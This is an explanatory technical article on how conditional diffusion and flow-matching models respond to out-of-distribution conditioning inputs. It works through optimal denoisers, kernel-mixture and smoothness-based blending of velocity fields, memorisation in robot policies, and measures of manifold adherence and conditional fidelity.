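# How conditional diffusion models behave on out-of-distribution conditioning inputs

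## What is a conditional diffusion model, and when is its input unfamiliar?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by turning random noise, step by step, into something resembling the examples in its training set. A conditional diffusion model does so while reading a second input, the condition c. Typical conditions include a text description of an image, a robot's observations, and the molecular properties of a protein that a new molecule should bind to (Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*). The aim is always to draw samples from p(x | c), the distribution of outputs x that go with the condition c.

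A condition is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it has little or no probability under the training distribution. Examples are a photograph of a dog for a robot that learned from pictures of a cup, or a pair of drugs for a model that learned from single drugs. The model still produces an output, because the standard sampling procedure has no step that rejects unfamiliar conditions. The output depends on how the model learned to remove noise and on where the condition enters the model.

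### Adding noise and taking it away

Most current practice goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their method starts with a fixed corruption process that involves no learning. It mixes a training output x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and their schedule shrinks the original signal to about 0.6% of its size by the end, so the final xₜ is almost pure noise. The formula also gives xₜ at any noise level directly, which reduces the computation needed for training.

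The network then learns to undo the corruption. Each training step draws an example, a random noise level t and fresh noise ε, and the network estimates the noise from xₜ and t. The loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², where ε_θ is the network's estimate. The network is called a denoiser because rearranging the formula for xₜ converts the noise estimate into an estimate of the clean x₀.

Many clean outputs could have produced the same noisy xₜ. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of these outputs, weighted by how probable each one is. This mean includes a large part of the training set when noise is high, but only a few outputs when noise is low.

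Sampling runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise, subtracts a scheduled fraction of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until no noise is left. Coarse structure appears before detail. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes three mathematically equivalent ways of writing the procedure: as repeated denoising, as movement along the score (the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable samples), and as movement along a velocity field, which gives each noisy sample a direction and a speed. For conditional models, Pfrommer and colleagues express the ideal velocity as a weighted sum of the noisy sample and the denoiser's estimate, with weights that depend only on the noise level.

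Many experiments on unfamiliar conditions use flow matching, a close relative that trains the velocity field directly. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced it as a general framework that includes the usual diffusion paths as special cases. The simplest version, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, use for robot control, joins a noise sample z to a training output x by a straight line:

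xₛ = s · x + (1 − s) · z

Here s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (data), the reverse of the convention above. The network is trained with squared error to predict the line's direction, x − z. To generate an output, a numerical solver starts at a random z and follows the learned velocity until s = 1. Lines for different training pairs cross, and at a crossing the network learns their average direction, so the sampling paths bend even though the training lines are straight. The ideal velocity at xₛ is (x̂ − xₛ)/(1 − s), where x̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the clean output, so the sample always moves toward the current estimate.

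### How the condition enters

A conditional diffusion model uses the same loss as an unconditional one, but its denoiser, ε_θ(xₜ, t, c), also takes the condition c as input. It trains on pairs of outputs and conditions, and the standard set-up adds noise only to the output.

In practice, c is usually a set of features computed from the raw input. For example, the robot controller in *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes a few recent camera images and outputs a short sequence of future movements. (In robotics, a "policy" is any rule that maps observations to actions.) A feature encoder, here a standard image network called ResNet-18 with a separate copy for each camera view, turns the images into a feature vector. The encoder and the denoiser train together. At run time, the encoder runs once per observation, and the denoiser reuses the result at every denoising step, ten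 of them in the real-robot experiments. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) also uses a state encoder, whose image embeddings modulate how actions are generated.

The denoiser can receive the feature vector in several ways. The simplest is concatenation, which attaches the condition to the noisy sample as extra input. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Flow Matching* (2023) concatenates a compressed low-resolution image with a noisy version of it. Feature-wise scaling, known as FiLM, works inside the network. Small layers compute a scale γ(c) and a shift β(c) for each channel from c, and replace the channel's activation h with γ(c) · h + β(c). The convolutional version of Diffusion Policy applies FiLM in every convolution layer. Its transformer version uses cross-attention in every block, so that each element of the noisy action sequence takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the observation.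 *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) contrasts FiLM with most imitation-learning methods, which use the observation directly as the network's input.

Whichever method a designer picks, c influences every denoising step, so an unfamiliar condition can alter the whole path from noise to output. Many systems also amplify the condition's effect during sampling through guidance, which increases the difference between the conditional and unconditional denoisers' predictions.

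### The deterministic predictor

The natural comparison for a conditional diffusion model is a regression network f(c), which learns from the same pairs by minimising ‖f(c) − x‖² and returns one output per condition. With enough data and capacity, it converges on the conditional mean, the average of all outputs that go with c. Pan and colleagues control for architecture by using their flow model's architecture for the regression network, with the noise and time inputs set to zero.

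A toy case shows how a deterministic predictor and a flow model differ. Suppose that for some familiar condition, half the training outputs are −1 (pass the obstacle on the left) and half are +1 (pass it on the right). The deterministic predictor returns 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. An ideal flow model's first estimate is also 0, because at s = 0 the sample is pure noise and holds no information about the output. At later steps the estimate is tanh(s · xₛ / (1 − s)²), where xₛ is the current sample. If the sample is at 0.3 when s = 0.5, the estimate is 0.54, so the sample moves towards +1. The estimate approaches +1 or −1 as the noise falls, and the sample finishes at one of those two values.

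So a diffusion model also computes averages, but over a shrinking set of candidates. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Pan and colleagues argue that common robot benchmarks rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, because the observations are high-dimensional and the demonstrations are sparse. The toy case also assumes that the denoiser is accurate for this particular c, which is false when c is unfamiliar.

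### Ways of being unfamiliar

The denoiser receives its condition from an encoder, which may map an unusual raw input to an ordinary feature vector. The encoder learns to produce useful features for training images, and nothing in that training pushes a photograph of a cat away from the features of a tabletop. If the cat's features land near those of a tabletop in the training data, the denoiser receives a familiar condition and generates the ordinary output for that tabletop. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of this kind for robot policies, in which the policy in effect finds the closest training image in its feature space and replays the movements that went with it. The experiments compare the movements, so the matching in feature space remains a hypothesis.

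Conversely, a lighting change that a person would barely notice may shift the features to a region that no training image reached. The encoder's design limits how this can happen. Chi and colleagues pool the image features with a spatial softmax, which reduces each feature map to an average position in the frame. These positions always stay inside the frame, so none can take an extreme value, but a strange image can still produce a combination of positions that never occurred in training. An experiment with strange images therefore tests the encoder and denoiser together, and may reveal little about the denoiser alone. Feeding feature vectors directly to the denoiser tests it separately.

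How far an input lies from the training conditions also matters. He and colleagues trained a policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup at different spots on a table. Their tests run from near to far: a cup between two demonstrated spots, a cup inside a square that the demonstrations left out, a cup outside the fixed camera's view, and pictures of cats and dogs. There is little reason to expect the same behaviour in all four cases, since the training data contain much that is relevant to the first and nothing about cats or dogs. Formal definitions tend to ignore these differences in distance. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, assume that valid conditions lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all feature vectors and call everything else off-manifold, however far it is from the surface.

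A condition with several parts can be new because it contains a new value or because it combines known values in a new way. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a laboratory that applies drugs to cells and photographs the result. The condition is a list of doses, one per drug, and the laboratory has data only for untreated cells and for each drug alone at one fixed dose. Twice the usual dose of the first drug is a new value. The first and second drugs together, each at its usual dose, are a new combination. In the second case, every dose in the list appeared in training, so the model has had the chance to learn what each drug does, but it may not be able to combine the effects.

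The correct output for an unfamiliar condition may resemble the training outputs or fall outside their range. A cup in a position not seen in training needs a grasp much like those in the training data, but two drugs given together may produce cells unlike any in the data. Soiffer and colleagues describe cases where typical samples of the correct answer lie in regions that are improbable under every distribution the model trained on. A model whose outputs always stay close to the training data can produce a correct grasp for the cup but cannot correctly generate such cells.

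### Four outcomes and two measures

An unfamiliar condition can lead to four broad results.

| Outcome | Does the output resemble training outputs? | Does it suit the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct extrapolation | Yes, unless the right answer lies outside the training range | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong output | Yes | No |
| Output that disregards the condition | Yes | Only by luck |
| Output unlike any training data | No | Usually not |

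Tsakonas and colleagues use the term "silent extrapolation" for when a model produces a plausible output for an unfamiliar condition, with no sign that anything is wrong. Their weather example is FourCastNet, a neural forecasting model. A version trained without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 cannot forecast a Category 5 storm, and predicts mild conditions as the storm approaches. FourCastNet is a deterministic predictor, so silent extrapolation is not unique to diffusion models.

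In a single sample, a misread condition can look the same as an ignored one. Telling them apart requires changing the condition and checking whether the distribution of outputs changes too. If it doesn't, the condition has no influence. The standard example is a model that samples from the marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of training outputs without regard to their conditions, but a model that produces the same output for every unfamiliar input also ignores the condition. *PFlow-T* (2026) describes a sharper test with handwritten digits, where the generated digit should have the same number of closed loops as the conditioning image. The test uses conditioning images whose loop count is unusual for their digit and checks whether the output keeps that count or drifts towards the training distribution.

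Real failures do not always fit neatly into one category. *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (2026) says that conditional generators on held-out conditions may give overly averaged samples or miss effects specific to the condition. A model that misses these effects is partly ignoring the condition. An averaged sample may be unlike any training output or merely bland, depending on how varied the data are.

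The table uses two separate quantities. Manifold adherence is how close outputs stay to the set of outputs seen in training, whether or not they suit the condition. Conditional fidelity is how well the output suits the given condition. The cup-grasping robot shows why one should not be substituted for the other.

He and colleagues score each movement's adherence to the training data as S = 1 − d/D, where d is the average distance between the robot's movement and the closest training movement, and D is the distance between that training movement and the second-closest. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. As an invented example, suppose two demonstrations grasped cups 10 cm apart and the test cup stands midway between them. For simplicity, treat each movement as the point where the gripper closes. A policy that replays one demonstration scores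 1 but misses the cup by 5 cm. It still ranks higher on adherence than a policy that blends the two demonstrations, which scores 0.5 and picks up the cup.

He and colleagues state explicitly that their score measures recall of training movements, not whether a movement is any good. When the input is a picture of a cat, a replayed grasp again scores close to 1, but fidelity to the condition is undefined because no grasp is the correct response to that picture. Far from the training data, researchers can often measure adherence but not fidelity, which may partly explain why adherence figures so prominently in the evidence.

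Whether an action counts as adherent depends on how adherence is measured. Pan and colleagues nudge a robot slightly off its demonstrated path and measure how far its next action falls outside the linear span of expert actions in neighbouring states. They report this off-manifold norm separately from validation error because policies with similar validation errors can have different norms. The measure takes some account of the condition because it uses neighbouring states, so an action suited to a distant part of the task can count as off-manifold. But a linear span also contains every weighted average of its members. Steering into the obstacle, which is the average of steering left and right, therefore has perfect adherence by this measure, though it would score 0.5 on He and colleagues' measure.

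## What does training settle about inputs the model has never seen?

Training determines the ideal denoiser only at conditions that occur in the training distribution, so it settles almost nothing about unfamiliar ones. A model's response to an unfamiliar condition depends on how its network extends what it learned. If the network treats the new condition as a weighted mixture of familiar ones, every output lands on the training data. This gives a theoretical reason to expect manifold adherence, although real networks don't necessarily work this way.

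### The loss separates over conditions

The algebra is simpler if the noisy sample is x = x₀ + σε, where σ is the noise level. This is the earlier formula for xₜ divided by √ᾱₜ, with σ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ). Let D(x, σ, c) be the denoiser's estimate of the clean output. Apart from how much each noise level counts, the training loss is

L = ∫ p(c) · L_c dc, where L_c = E[ ‖D(x, σ, c) − x₀‖² | c ]

Each L_c involves only the denoiser's values at that one condition, so the minimisation decouples across conditions, as Pfrommer and colleagues note. The best estimate is the conditional mean E[x₀ | x, c] wherever p(c) is positive. Where p(c) is zero, L_c has no effect on the total, so a denoiser that returns sensible grasps there has the same loss as one that returns a vector of enormous numbers. More data from the same distribution would not distinguish the two denoisers.

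A conditional diffusion model uses the same weights for every conditioning input, so training also changes its outputs for inputs it has never seen. But the training loss doesn't depend on those outputs.

In the standard set-up, training adds Gaussian noise to the sample but not to the condition. This noise has positive density everywhere, so for a familiar condition the loss covers every possible noisy sample, although very improbable ones hardly affect it. The noise does not extend this coverage to unfamiliar conditions.

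All of this also applies to a deterministic predictor, whose loss separates over conditions in the same way. If diffusion and regression models behave differently on unfamiliar conditions, the difference must come from how they generalise.

When conditions are continuous, as feature vectors are, any single condition has probability zero, even one from the middle of the training distribution, so training alone does not determine the ideal conditional density there. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, deal with this by choosing the version of the density that is continuous. Continuity determines the ideal density at a familiar condition, because the conditions around it have positive probability as a group, but not at an unfamiliar condition, which has no such neighbours.

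### Why accuracy theorems stop at the training distribution

Several theorems show that conditional diffusion models learn the right distribution given enough data. A strong example comes from Tang, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation*. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With n training pairs, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the average error shrinks at the rate

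n^(−1/(2 + d_c/α_c + d_x/α_x))

Here d_c and d_x are the dimensions of the condition and the output, and α_c and α_x measure how smoothly the true conditional density varies with each. If both ratios equal 2, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. A second theorem, which uses a different distance between distributions, covers data on lower-dimensional surfaces. Its rate depends on the dimensions of those surfaces, which may be far smaller than those of the surrounding space.

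Both theorems concern the error averaged over conditions drawn from the training distribution, so a model can be arbitrarily bad on a set of conditions with zero probability without changing this average. A small average also allows large errors on rare training conditions. If a group makes up 1% of the training distribution, the error on that group can be 1, the maximum possible, while the average error is only 0.01. Tang and colleagues assume that the true distribution changes smoothly with the condition, which lets the model use data from nearby conditions, but this assumption covers only the range of the training conditions.

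Altekrüger and colleagues prove that a small average error implies a small error at a particular condition under two assumptions. The training density must be high enough throughout a small ball around the condition, and the true distribution and the model's outputs must both change at a limited rate as the condition changes. The first assumption guarantees that the ball contains a definite share of the training distribution, so a model with a small average error must have a small error at some point in the ball. The second ensures that the error at the centre cannot be much larger.

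For an average error of ε and a condition with n dimensions, the resulting bound is proportional to ε^(1/(n+1)). With two dimensions and ε = 0.001, this factor is 0.1. With 512 dimensions, a plausible size for a feature vector, it is 0.987, so reducing the average error barely tightens the bound. This weakness applies to familiar conditions too.

The bound also weakens as the training density at the condition falls. In two dimensions, one version of it contains a term that grows a thousandfold when the density drops tenfold. At zero density the argument fails, because there may be no training data in the ball. Altekrüger and colleagues conclude that we should not generally expect a good estimate at an individual out-of-distribution condition. They cite experiments by Hong and colleagues (2022) in which conditional normalizing flows, generative models built from invertible networks, became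 unstable on such inputs. A model can still extrapolate well, however, even without a guarantee.

### The exact optimum for a finite dataset

With a finite training set, the ideal denoiser has an explicit formula. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) uses the name "empirical optimal denoiser" for it, and *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) derives it for several common ways of writing the noise. For an unconditional model trained on outputs x₁, …, x_N, it is

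D(x, σ) = Σᵢ xᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the weighted mean described earlier, with its weights written out: each training output counts according to its distance from the noisy sample.

When the conditions are a small set of labels, the same formula applies to the training outputs that share a label. Camera images, however, rarely repeat exactly. If every training condition cᵢ occurs once, it has only one clean output, so the optimum is D(x, σ, cᵢ) = xᵢ for every noisy sample. A perfectly fitted conditional diffusion model is then a lookup table that returns one output per training condition, whatever noise it starts from, and is undefined for all other conditions. A perfectly fitted regression network is the same table, so any advantage of diffusion on new conditions has to come from how the model generalizes beyond the training conditions.

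### Treating a new condition as a mixture of known ones

One way to handle conditions missing from the training data is to let each training example also count for conditions near its own. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, do this for robot control without training a network. Binder, Dasgupta and Oberai (2026), in *Closed-form conditional diffusion models for data assimilation*, derive essentially the same formula for estimating the state of a physical system from noisy measurements.

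The derivation starts by replacing each training condition cᵢ with a Gaussian bump of width h. At a new condition c, training example i then has the weight

wᵢ = exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖c − cⱼ‖²/2h²)

The weights add up to 1, and the estimated distribution of outputs at c gives probability wᵢ to each xᵢ. Adding noise turns this into a mixture of Gaussians centred on the training outputs. The ideal denoiser for the mixture is

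D(x, σ, c) = Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ, with rᵢ proportional to wᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

The condition affects the estimate only through wᵢ, and the noisy sample affects it only through the exponential. As σ falls, the exponential gives more weight to the training output closest to the sample. For the unconditional case, *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) bounds the total weight on all the other training points when the sample is a noisy copy of one of them. This bound shrinks exponentially as the noise variance falls relative to the squared distances between points.

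Exact sampling with this denoiser reproduces the distribution it was derived from, so the result is x₁ with probability w₁, x₂ with probability w₂, and so on. This holds for any weights, so an unfamiliar condition can change which training output appears but cannot produce a new one. Some versions relax this slightly. For example, Binder and colleagues give each training output a small Gaussian bump, so their samples land near the training outputs instead of exactly on them.

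Regression with the same weights minimises Σᵢ wᵢ‖f − xᵢ‖², which gives the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. This is Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression. The weighted average is also the diffusion model's estimate at very high noise, where rᵢ is almost equal to wᵢ.

### An example with two training outputs

Suppose there are two training outputs, −1 and +1, and an unfamiliar condition gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The diffusion model returns −1 in 70% of draws and +1 in 30%. With a deterministic solver, paths cannot cross in one dimension, so the lowest 70% of starting values end at −1 and the rest at +1. Regression returns 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 every time, which is not a training output. Altekrüger and colleagues note more generally that an estimator that minimises mean squared error can return values that the distribution of true outputs does not contain.

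Whether −0.4 is a worse answer depends on the task. If −1 and +1 are the two ways around the earlier obstacle, −0.4 leads to a collision. If they are gripper positions and the cup is at −0.4, regression is exactly right and diffusion misses by 0.6 or 1.4. Mishra and Manchester argue that weighted averages of robot actions are often reasonable actions, unlike averages of images.

The example also shows at which noise levels the condition affects the estimate. For a noisy sample at x, the likelihood ratio of −1 to +1 is exp(−2x/σ²). The weight ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, at every noise level. For a sample at −0.8, the table shows how the estimate changes if the condition's weights are swapped.

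| Noise level σ | Likelihood ratio favouring −1 | Estimate with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Estimate with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.43 | +0.37 |
| 2 | 1.49 | −0.55 | +0.22 |
| 1 | 4.95 | −0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 602 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0.1 | e^160 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At σ = 2, the condition affects the estimate more than the sample does, and swapping the weights changes the estimate's sign. At σ = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is about 3 × 10^69, so a weight ratio of 2.3 in either direction has no visible effect.

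The two outputs are equally probable when the sample is at x = 0.42σ². At σ = 2 this boundary is at 1.7, so even a sample at +1.5 more probably came from −1. At σ = 0.1 the boundary is at 0.004, almost exactly halfway between the two outputs. The condition therefore affects the sample early, by influencing which side it moves towards. The late steps depend on the sample's own position and place it on the data.

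### What happens further from the training conditions

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 were an assumption, and they suit a condition that lies between training conditions. Suppose that training paired −1 with c = 0 and +1 with c = 1, and that the Gaussian bumps have width h = 0.5. The weights are then 0.7 and 0.3 at c = 0.29. At c = 3, well outside the training range, +1 outweighs −1 by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Diffusion and regression give practically the same answer there, because the nearest training condition has almost all the weight.

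Mishra and Manchester observe that in their method the nearest data point dominates where observations are sparse, and the policy replays that point's action. They compare this to the action memorisation other researchers report in trained robot policies.

However, the collapse onto the nearest condition comes from the shape of the bump. If the weights are proportional to 1/(1 + ‖c − cᵢ‖²), they fall off slowly and become more equal with distance. At c = 100 they are 0.495 and 0.505, so diffusion samples −1 or +1 about equally often, which here is the marginal distribution, and regression returns 0.01. Far from the data, diffusion therefore reproduces the nearest example under the first shape but disregards the condition under the second. Both shapes have zero loss at unfamiliar conditions, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

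The choice of features and bump width also matters. *Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026), which applies a similar construction to the motion of physical systems, notes that accuracy depends on the dimension of the condition, the bump width and the amount of data. Dimension is a severe problem for raw images, because in very high dimensions all training points are nearly the same distance from a new one. Mishra and Manchester expect the method to need compact features in which distance reflects relevance to the task.

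So the mixture model predicts a clear advantage in adherence for diffusion only when the weights are spread over several training outputs and the average of those outputs is implausible.

### The assumption behind the argument

The argument requires the condition to act only through the weights wᵢ. A trained network isn't restricted in this way. It receives the condition as input at every step, so an unfamiliar feature vector can directly change even the late estimates.

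Suppose we change the example so that the network computes Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ + b(c), where the offset b(c) is zero at every familiar condition and 0.5 at the unfamiliar one. Its training loss is the same as the original denoiser's. But at the unfamiliar condition, its low-noise estimate is the nearest training output plus 0.5, so the samples finish at −0.5 and +1.5, neither of which is in the training data. FiLM layers can produce this kind of error because their scales and shifts depend on the condition at every noise level.

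There is still some reason to expect the condition to have little influence late in sampling, when noise is low. Suppose two familiar conditions are equally common, one always paired with −1 and the other with +1. At σ = 2, a denoiser that ignores the condition has an average squared error of about 0.8, and using the condition reduces this to zero. At σ = 0.1, the error is practically zero even without the condition, because the noisy sample is almost always close to the correct value. Using the condition therefore lowers the training loss substantially at high noise and hardly at all at low noise. If the network does learn to ignore the condition at low noise, the late steps will work normally even when the condition is unfamiliar. But the loss does not rule out a network that also uses the condition in those steps, as long as its estimates are right for the familiar conditions.

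Evidence conflicts on whether trained networks behave like the mixture. Mishra and Manchester compare their closed-form policy with trained diffusion policies on simulated robot tasks. The closed-form policy also averages its estimate over slightly perturbed copies of the noisy sample, which lets it produce actions between similar training actions. When pushing a T-shaped block to a target, it scores 0.80, against 0.79 for a trained transformer policy. Both policies also tend to get stuck in a loop when the block is in one particular part of the screen. When picking up a can, however, the closed-form policy succeeds 29% of the time and the transformer 100%. Mishra and Manchester suspect that the gap arises because the can starts in a wider range of positions. If so, the trained network generalises across conditions in a way that their distance-based weights do not capture.

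Pfrommer and colleagues found more direct evidence against the mixture, which is by construction the ideal denoiser for its own outputs. They tested whether trained conditional models are also ideal denoisers for their own outputs, using handwritten digits, images of clothing and paths through a maze. The models consistently departed from this ideal, and neither larger networks nor more data removed the discrepancy. They suggest this happens because networks combine the velocity fields of familiar conditions with weights that depend on the condition alone. In the mixture, rᵢ also depends on the noisy sample, and this dependence pulls the late steps onto a training output.

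Trained networks also fall short of the exact optimum at familiar conditions, which is why they can generate anything new. Mishra and Manchester list several explanations from earlier work, including underfitting and architectural constraints. A real diffusion model that behaved roughly like the mixture would therefore produce outputs near the training data, with some blending between similar examples. For an unfamiliar condition, how far its outputs are from the training data depends on the network, and the training objective does not limit that distance.

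## Does a smooth response to the input keep samples near the data?

Neural networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly with their inputs. This tendency may determine how a diffusion model responds to unfamiliar conditions, where the loss has no influence, but it doesn't guarantee that samples stay near the data. A network that responds to the condition as smoothly as its training data allow will blend the velocity fields of familiar conditions. The blend keeps samples near the data if those conditions share the same possible outputs, but otherwise it can take samples far from anything in the training set.

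### The smoothest model that fits the data

Pfrommer and colleagues develop this idea in two theorems. Their Theorem 2 covers a condition that is a single number and takes only the values c₁, …, c_N in training. It assumes that the model matches the ideal velocity field v* exactly at each of these values. Many models do this, and the theorem further assumes that training selects the one with the least curvature in c, measured by the integral of the squared second derivative of the velocity. That model is

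v(x, σ, c) = Σᵢ pᵢ(c) · v*(x, σ, cᵢ)

The weights pᵢ(c) depend only on the condition, not on the noisy sample x or the noise level σ.

With x and σ fixed, the proof uses the smoothest curve through the N known velocities, which is the classical cubic spline. This spline joins cubic pieces between the known points and continues in a straight line beyond the first and last. Its value at any condition is a weighted sum of the known velocities. The weights at that condition depend only on where the known conditions lie along the axis, so they are the same for every noisy sample. With two known conditions, the spline is a straight line throughout.

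Pfrommer and colleagues call this behaviour self-guidance because ordinary guidance also adds velocity fields with fixed weights. For example, adding twice the difference between the conditional and unconditional fields to the unconditional field gives the conditional field a weight of 2 and the unconditional field a weight of −1. In self-guidance, the weights come from the network's smoothness rather than a designer's choice.

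The weights always add up to 1, because the smoothest curve through equal heights is flat. Each velocity is a weighted sum of the noisy sample and the denoiser's estimate, so blending the velocity fields is the same as blending the denoisers:

D(x, σ, c) = Σᵢ pᵢ(c) · D(x, σ, cᵢ)

Like spline weights, the weights in the previous section's mixture model add up to 1. But the mixture model's weights are never negative, and they shift towards whichever training output is closest to the noisy sample. Spline weights don't shift this way, and they can be negative even between familiar conditions. For example, with known conditions at 0, 1 and 2, the weights at c = 1.5 are about −0.09, 0.69 and 0.41.

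The theorem assumes an idealised learner. Pfrommer and colleagues note that real networks also respond smoothly to the noisy sample, and that a fuller theory would penalise curvature in both inputs. They left this out because it makes the exact solution much harder to find.

### What happens to two training outputs

Theorem 2 can be applied to the earlier example, in which training pairs −1 with c = 0 and +1 with c = 1. Pfrommer and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows directly from their result. Each condition has only one output, so the ideal denoiser returns −1 at c = 0 and +1 at c = 1, whatever the noisy sample. The weights are 1 − c and c, which gives

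D(x, σ, c) = (1 − c) · (−1) + c · (+1) = 2c − 1

The estimate does not depend on the noise, so every sample ends at 2c − 1. The table compares this with the mixture model, using Gaussian bumps of width 0.5 as before.

| Condition c | Weights on the two velocity fields | Output of the smoothest model | Output of the mixture model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | −0.5 | −1 in 73% of draws, otherwise +1 |
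| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −1 or +1, equally often |
| 2 | −1 and 2 | 3 | +1 in 99.8% of draws |

The smoothest regression function through the same two points is also 2c − 1, so here diffusion stays no closer to the data than a deterministic predictor does. Both return the average of the two training outputs at c = 0.5, and both return 3 at c = 2, which is as far from the nearest training output as the two training outputs are from each other.

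A small spread in the training outputs doesn't change this. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that if two familiar conditions have normally distributed outputs with equal variance, blending their fields gives exactly the field for a normal distribution with the weighted mean and the same variance. Their proof allows any weights that add up to 1, including −1 and 2, so the samples at c = 2 would scatter around 3 as tightly as the training outputs do around −1 and +1.

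An output of 3 is the correct extrapolation if the true output rises by 2 for each unit of c, and the mixture model can never produce it. If −1 and +1 are the only valid outputs, 3 fails on both adherence and fidelity.

### When blending leaves samples on the data

The result changes if both familiar conditions allow both outputs. Suppose that at c = 0 the output is −1 in 90% of cases and +1 in 10%, and that at c = 1 the proportions are reversed. When noise is low, both ideal denoisers return whichever output is closer to the noisy sample. If that is +1, the blend at c = 2 is −1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 1. Because the weights −1 and 2 add up to 1, the blend equals the output that both denoisers return, and the sample settles on a training output.

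The condition still matters when noise is high, because the two denoisers then return different conditional means, roughly −0.8 and +0.8. Their blend at c = 2 is 2.4, so the early steps move the sample toward a point well outside the training range, and the late steps correct this. The unfamiliar condition changes how often each output appears but doesn't produce new outputs, much as in the mixture model.

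So self-guidance preserves adherence when familiar conditions share a set of possible outputs and differ only in how probable each one is, but it tends to break adherence when each condition has its own output. Robot control may often be closer to the second case if, as Pan and colleagues argued, demonstrations rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The field for each familiar observation then points towards that observation's action, and a blend of these fields points towards a weighted combination of the actions.

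### When conditions fill a continuous region

Camera features and text embeddings vary continuously, so training conditions may fill a region with no gaps to bridge. The loss then determines the ideal field throughout the region, and smoothness can only compete with it. Theorem 3 models this by adding a penalty to the loss: λ times the average squared second derivative of the velocity with respect to c. For conditions distributed uniformly over a region, Pfrommer and colleagues derive the minimiser

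v(x, σ, c) = ∫ k(c − c′) · v*(x, σ, c′) dc′

where the integral covers the region. The kernel k weights each condition c′ by its position relative to c. It multiplies variation of frequency ξ by 1/(1 + λ‖ξ‖⁴), so slow changes with the condition survive and rapid ones mostly disappear. As λ approaches zero, the averaging becomes more and more local until only v* at c itself remains.

This formula implies that even familiar conditions can produce outputs that are not in the training data. Suppose the correct output is −1 when c is below 0.5 and +1 when c is above it. The local average at the jump is 0 by symmetry, and the outputs pass smoothly from −1 to +1 across a band around c = 0.5. Regression with the same penalty would blur the jump in the same way.

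However, the proof assumes that the joint density of the condition and the noisy sample is constant across conditions, which a uniform distribution of conditions does not ensure. The approximation is reasonable at high noise, where all conditions lead to nearly the same noisy samples. At low noise, a given sample is far more probable under some conditions than others, and an exact solution would give those conditions more weight. This weighting would restore some of the dependence on the noisy sample that pulls the mixture model's late steps onto the data.

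The formula also fails at the edge of the region. If v* is the same at every condition, it has no curvature to penalise, so the minimiser should equal v* everywhere. But when c is at the edge, about half the kernel lies outside the region, so the formula returns only about half of v*. Theorem 3 is therefore approximate in the interior of the training distribution and does not cover conditions outside the distribution.

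### Measuring whether a model denoises

Blending two velocity fields usually gives a process that does not denoise any distribution. At each noise level, the blend corresponds to a product of the two noisy distributions, each raised to the power of its weight. True denoising requires the distributions at all noise levels to come from adding noise to one clean distribution, and these products generally do not.

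For example, suppose that outputs are normally distributed around 0 at both training conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a blend of the fields for these two conditions does not denoise according to the original noise schedule. Solving the sampling equations for this example at c = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.32 for DDIM, a sampler usually run without fresh noise, and 0.22 for DDPM, the original sampler of Ho and colleagues, which adds fresh noise at each step. With a true denoiser and small enough steps, the two would agree. At c = 2, DDIM produces a standard deviation of 10, ten times that of the more variable training condition.

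Pfrommer and colleagues introduce a measure called Schedule Deviation to detect this in trained networks. For a given condition, they generate a batch of outputs from the model, add noise to them, and calculate the ideal velocity field for those outputs with the weighted-mean formula. They then ask how the density of noisy samples would begin to change under the model's field and under the ideal one:

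Schedule Deviation = ∫ | ∂p_model/∂s − ∂p_ideal/∂s | dx

Here s is the position along the noise schedule, and both densities start out equal at the level being tested. Adding up the deviation over all levels gives a total for the condition. They prove that this total is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between the noisy distributions the model passes through and the ideal ones.

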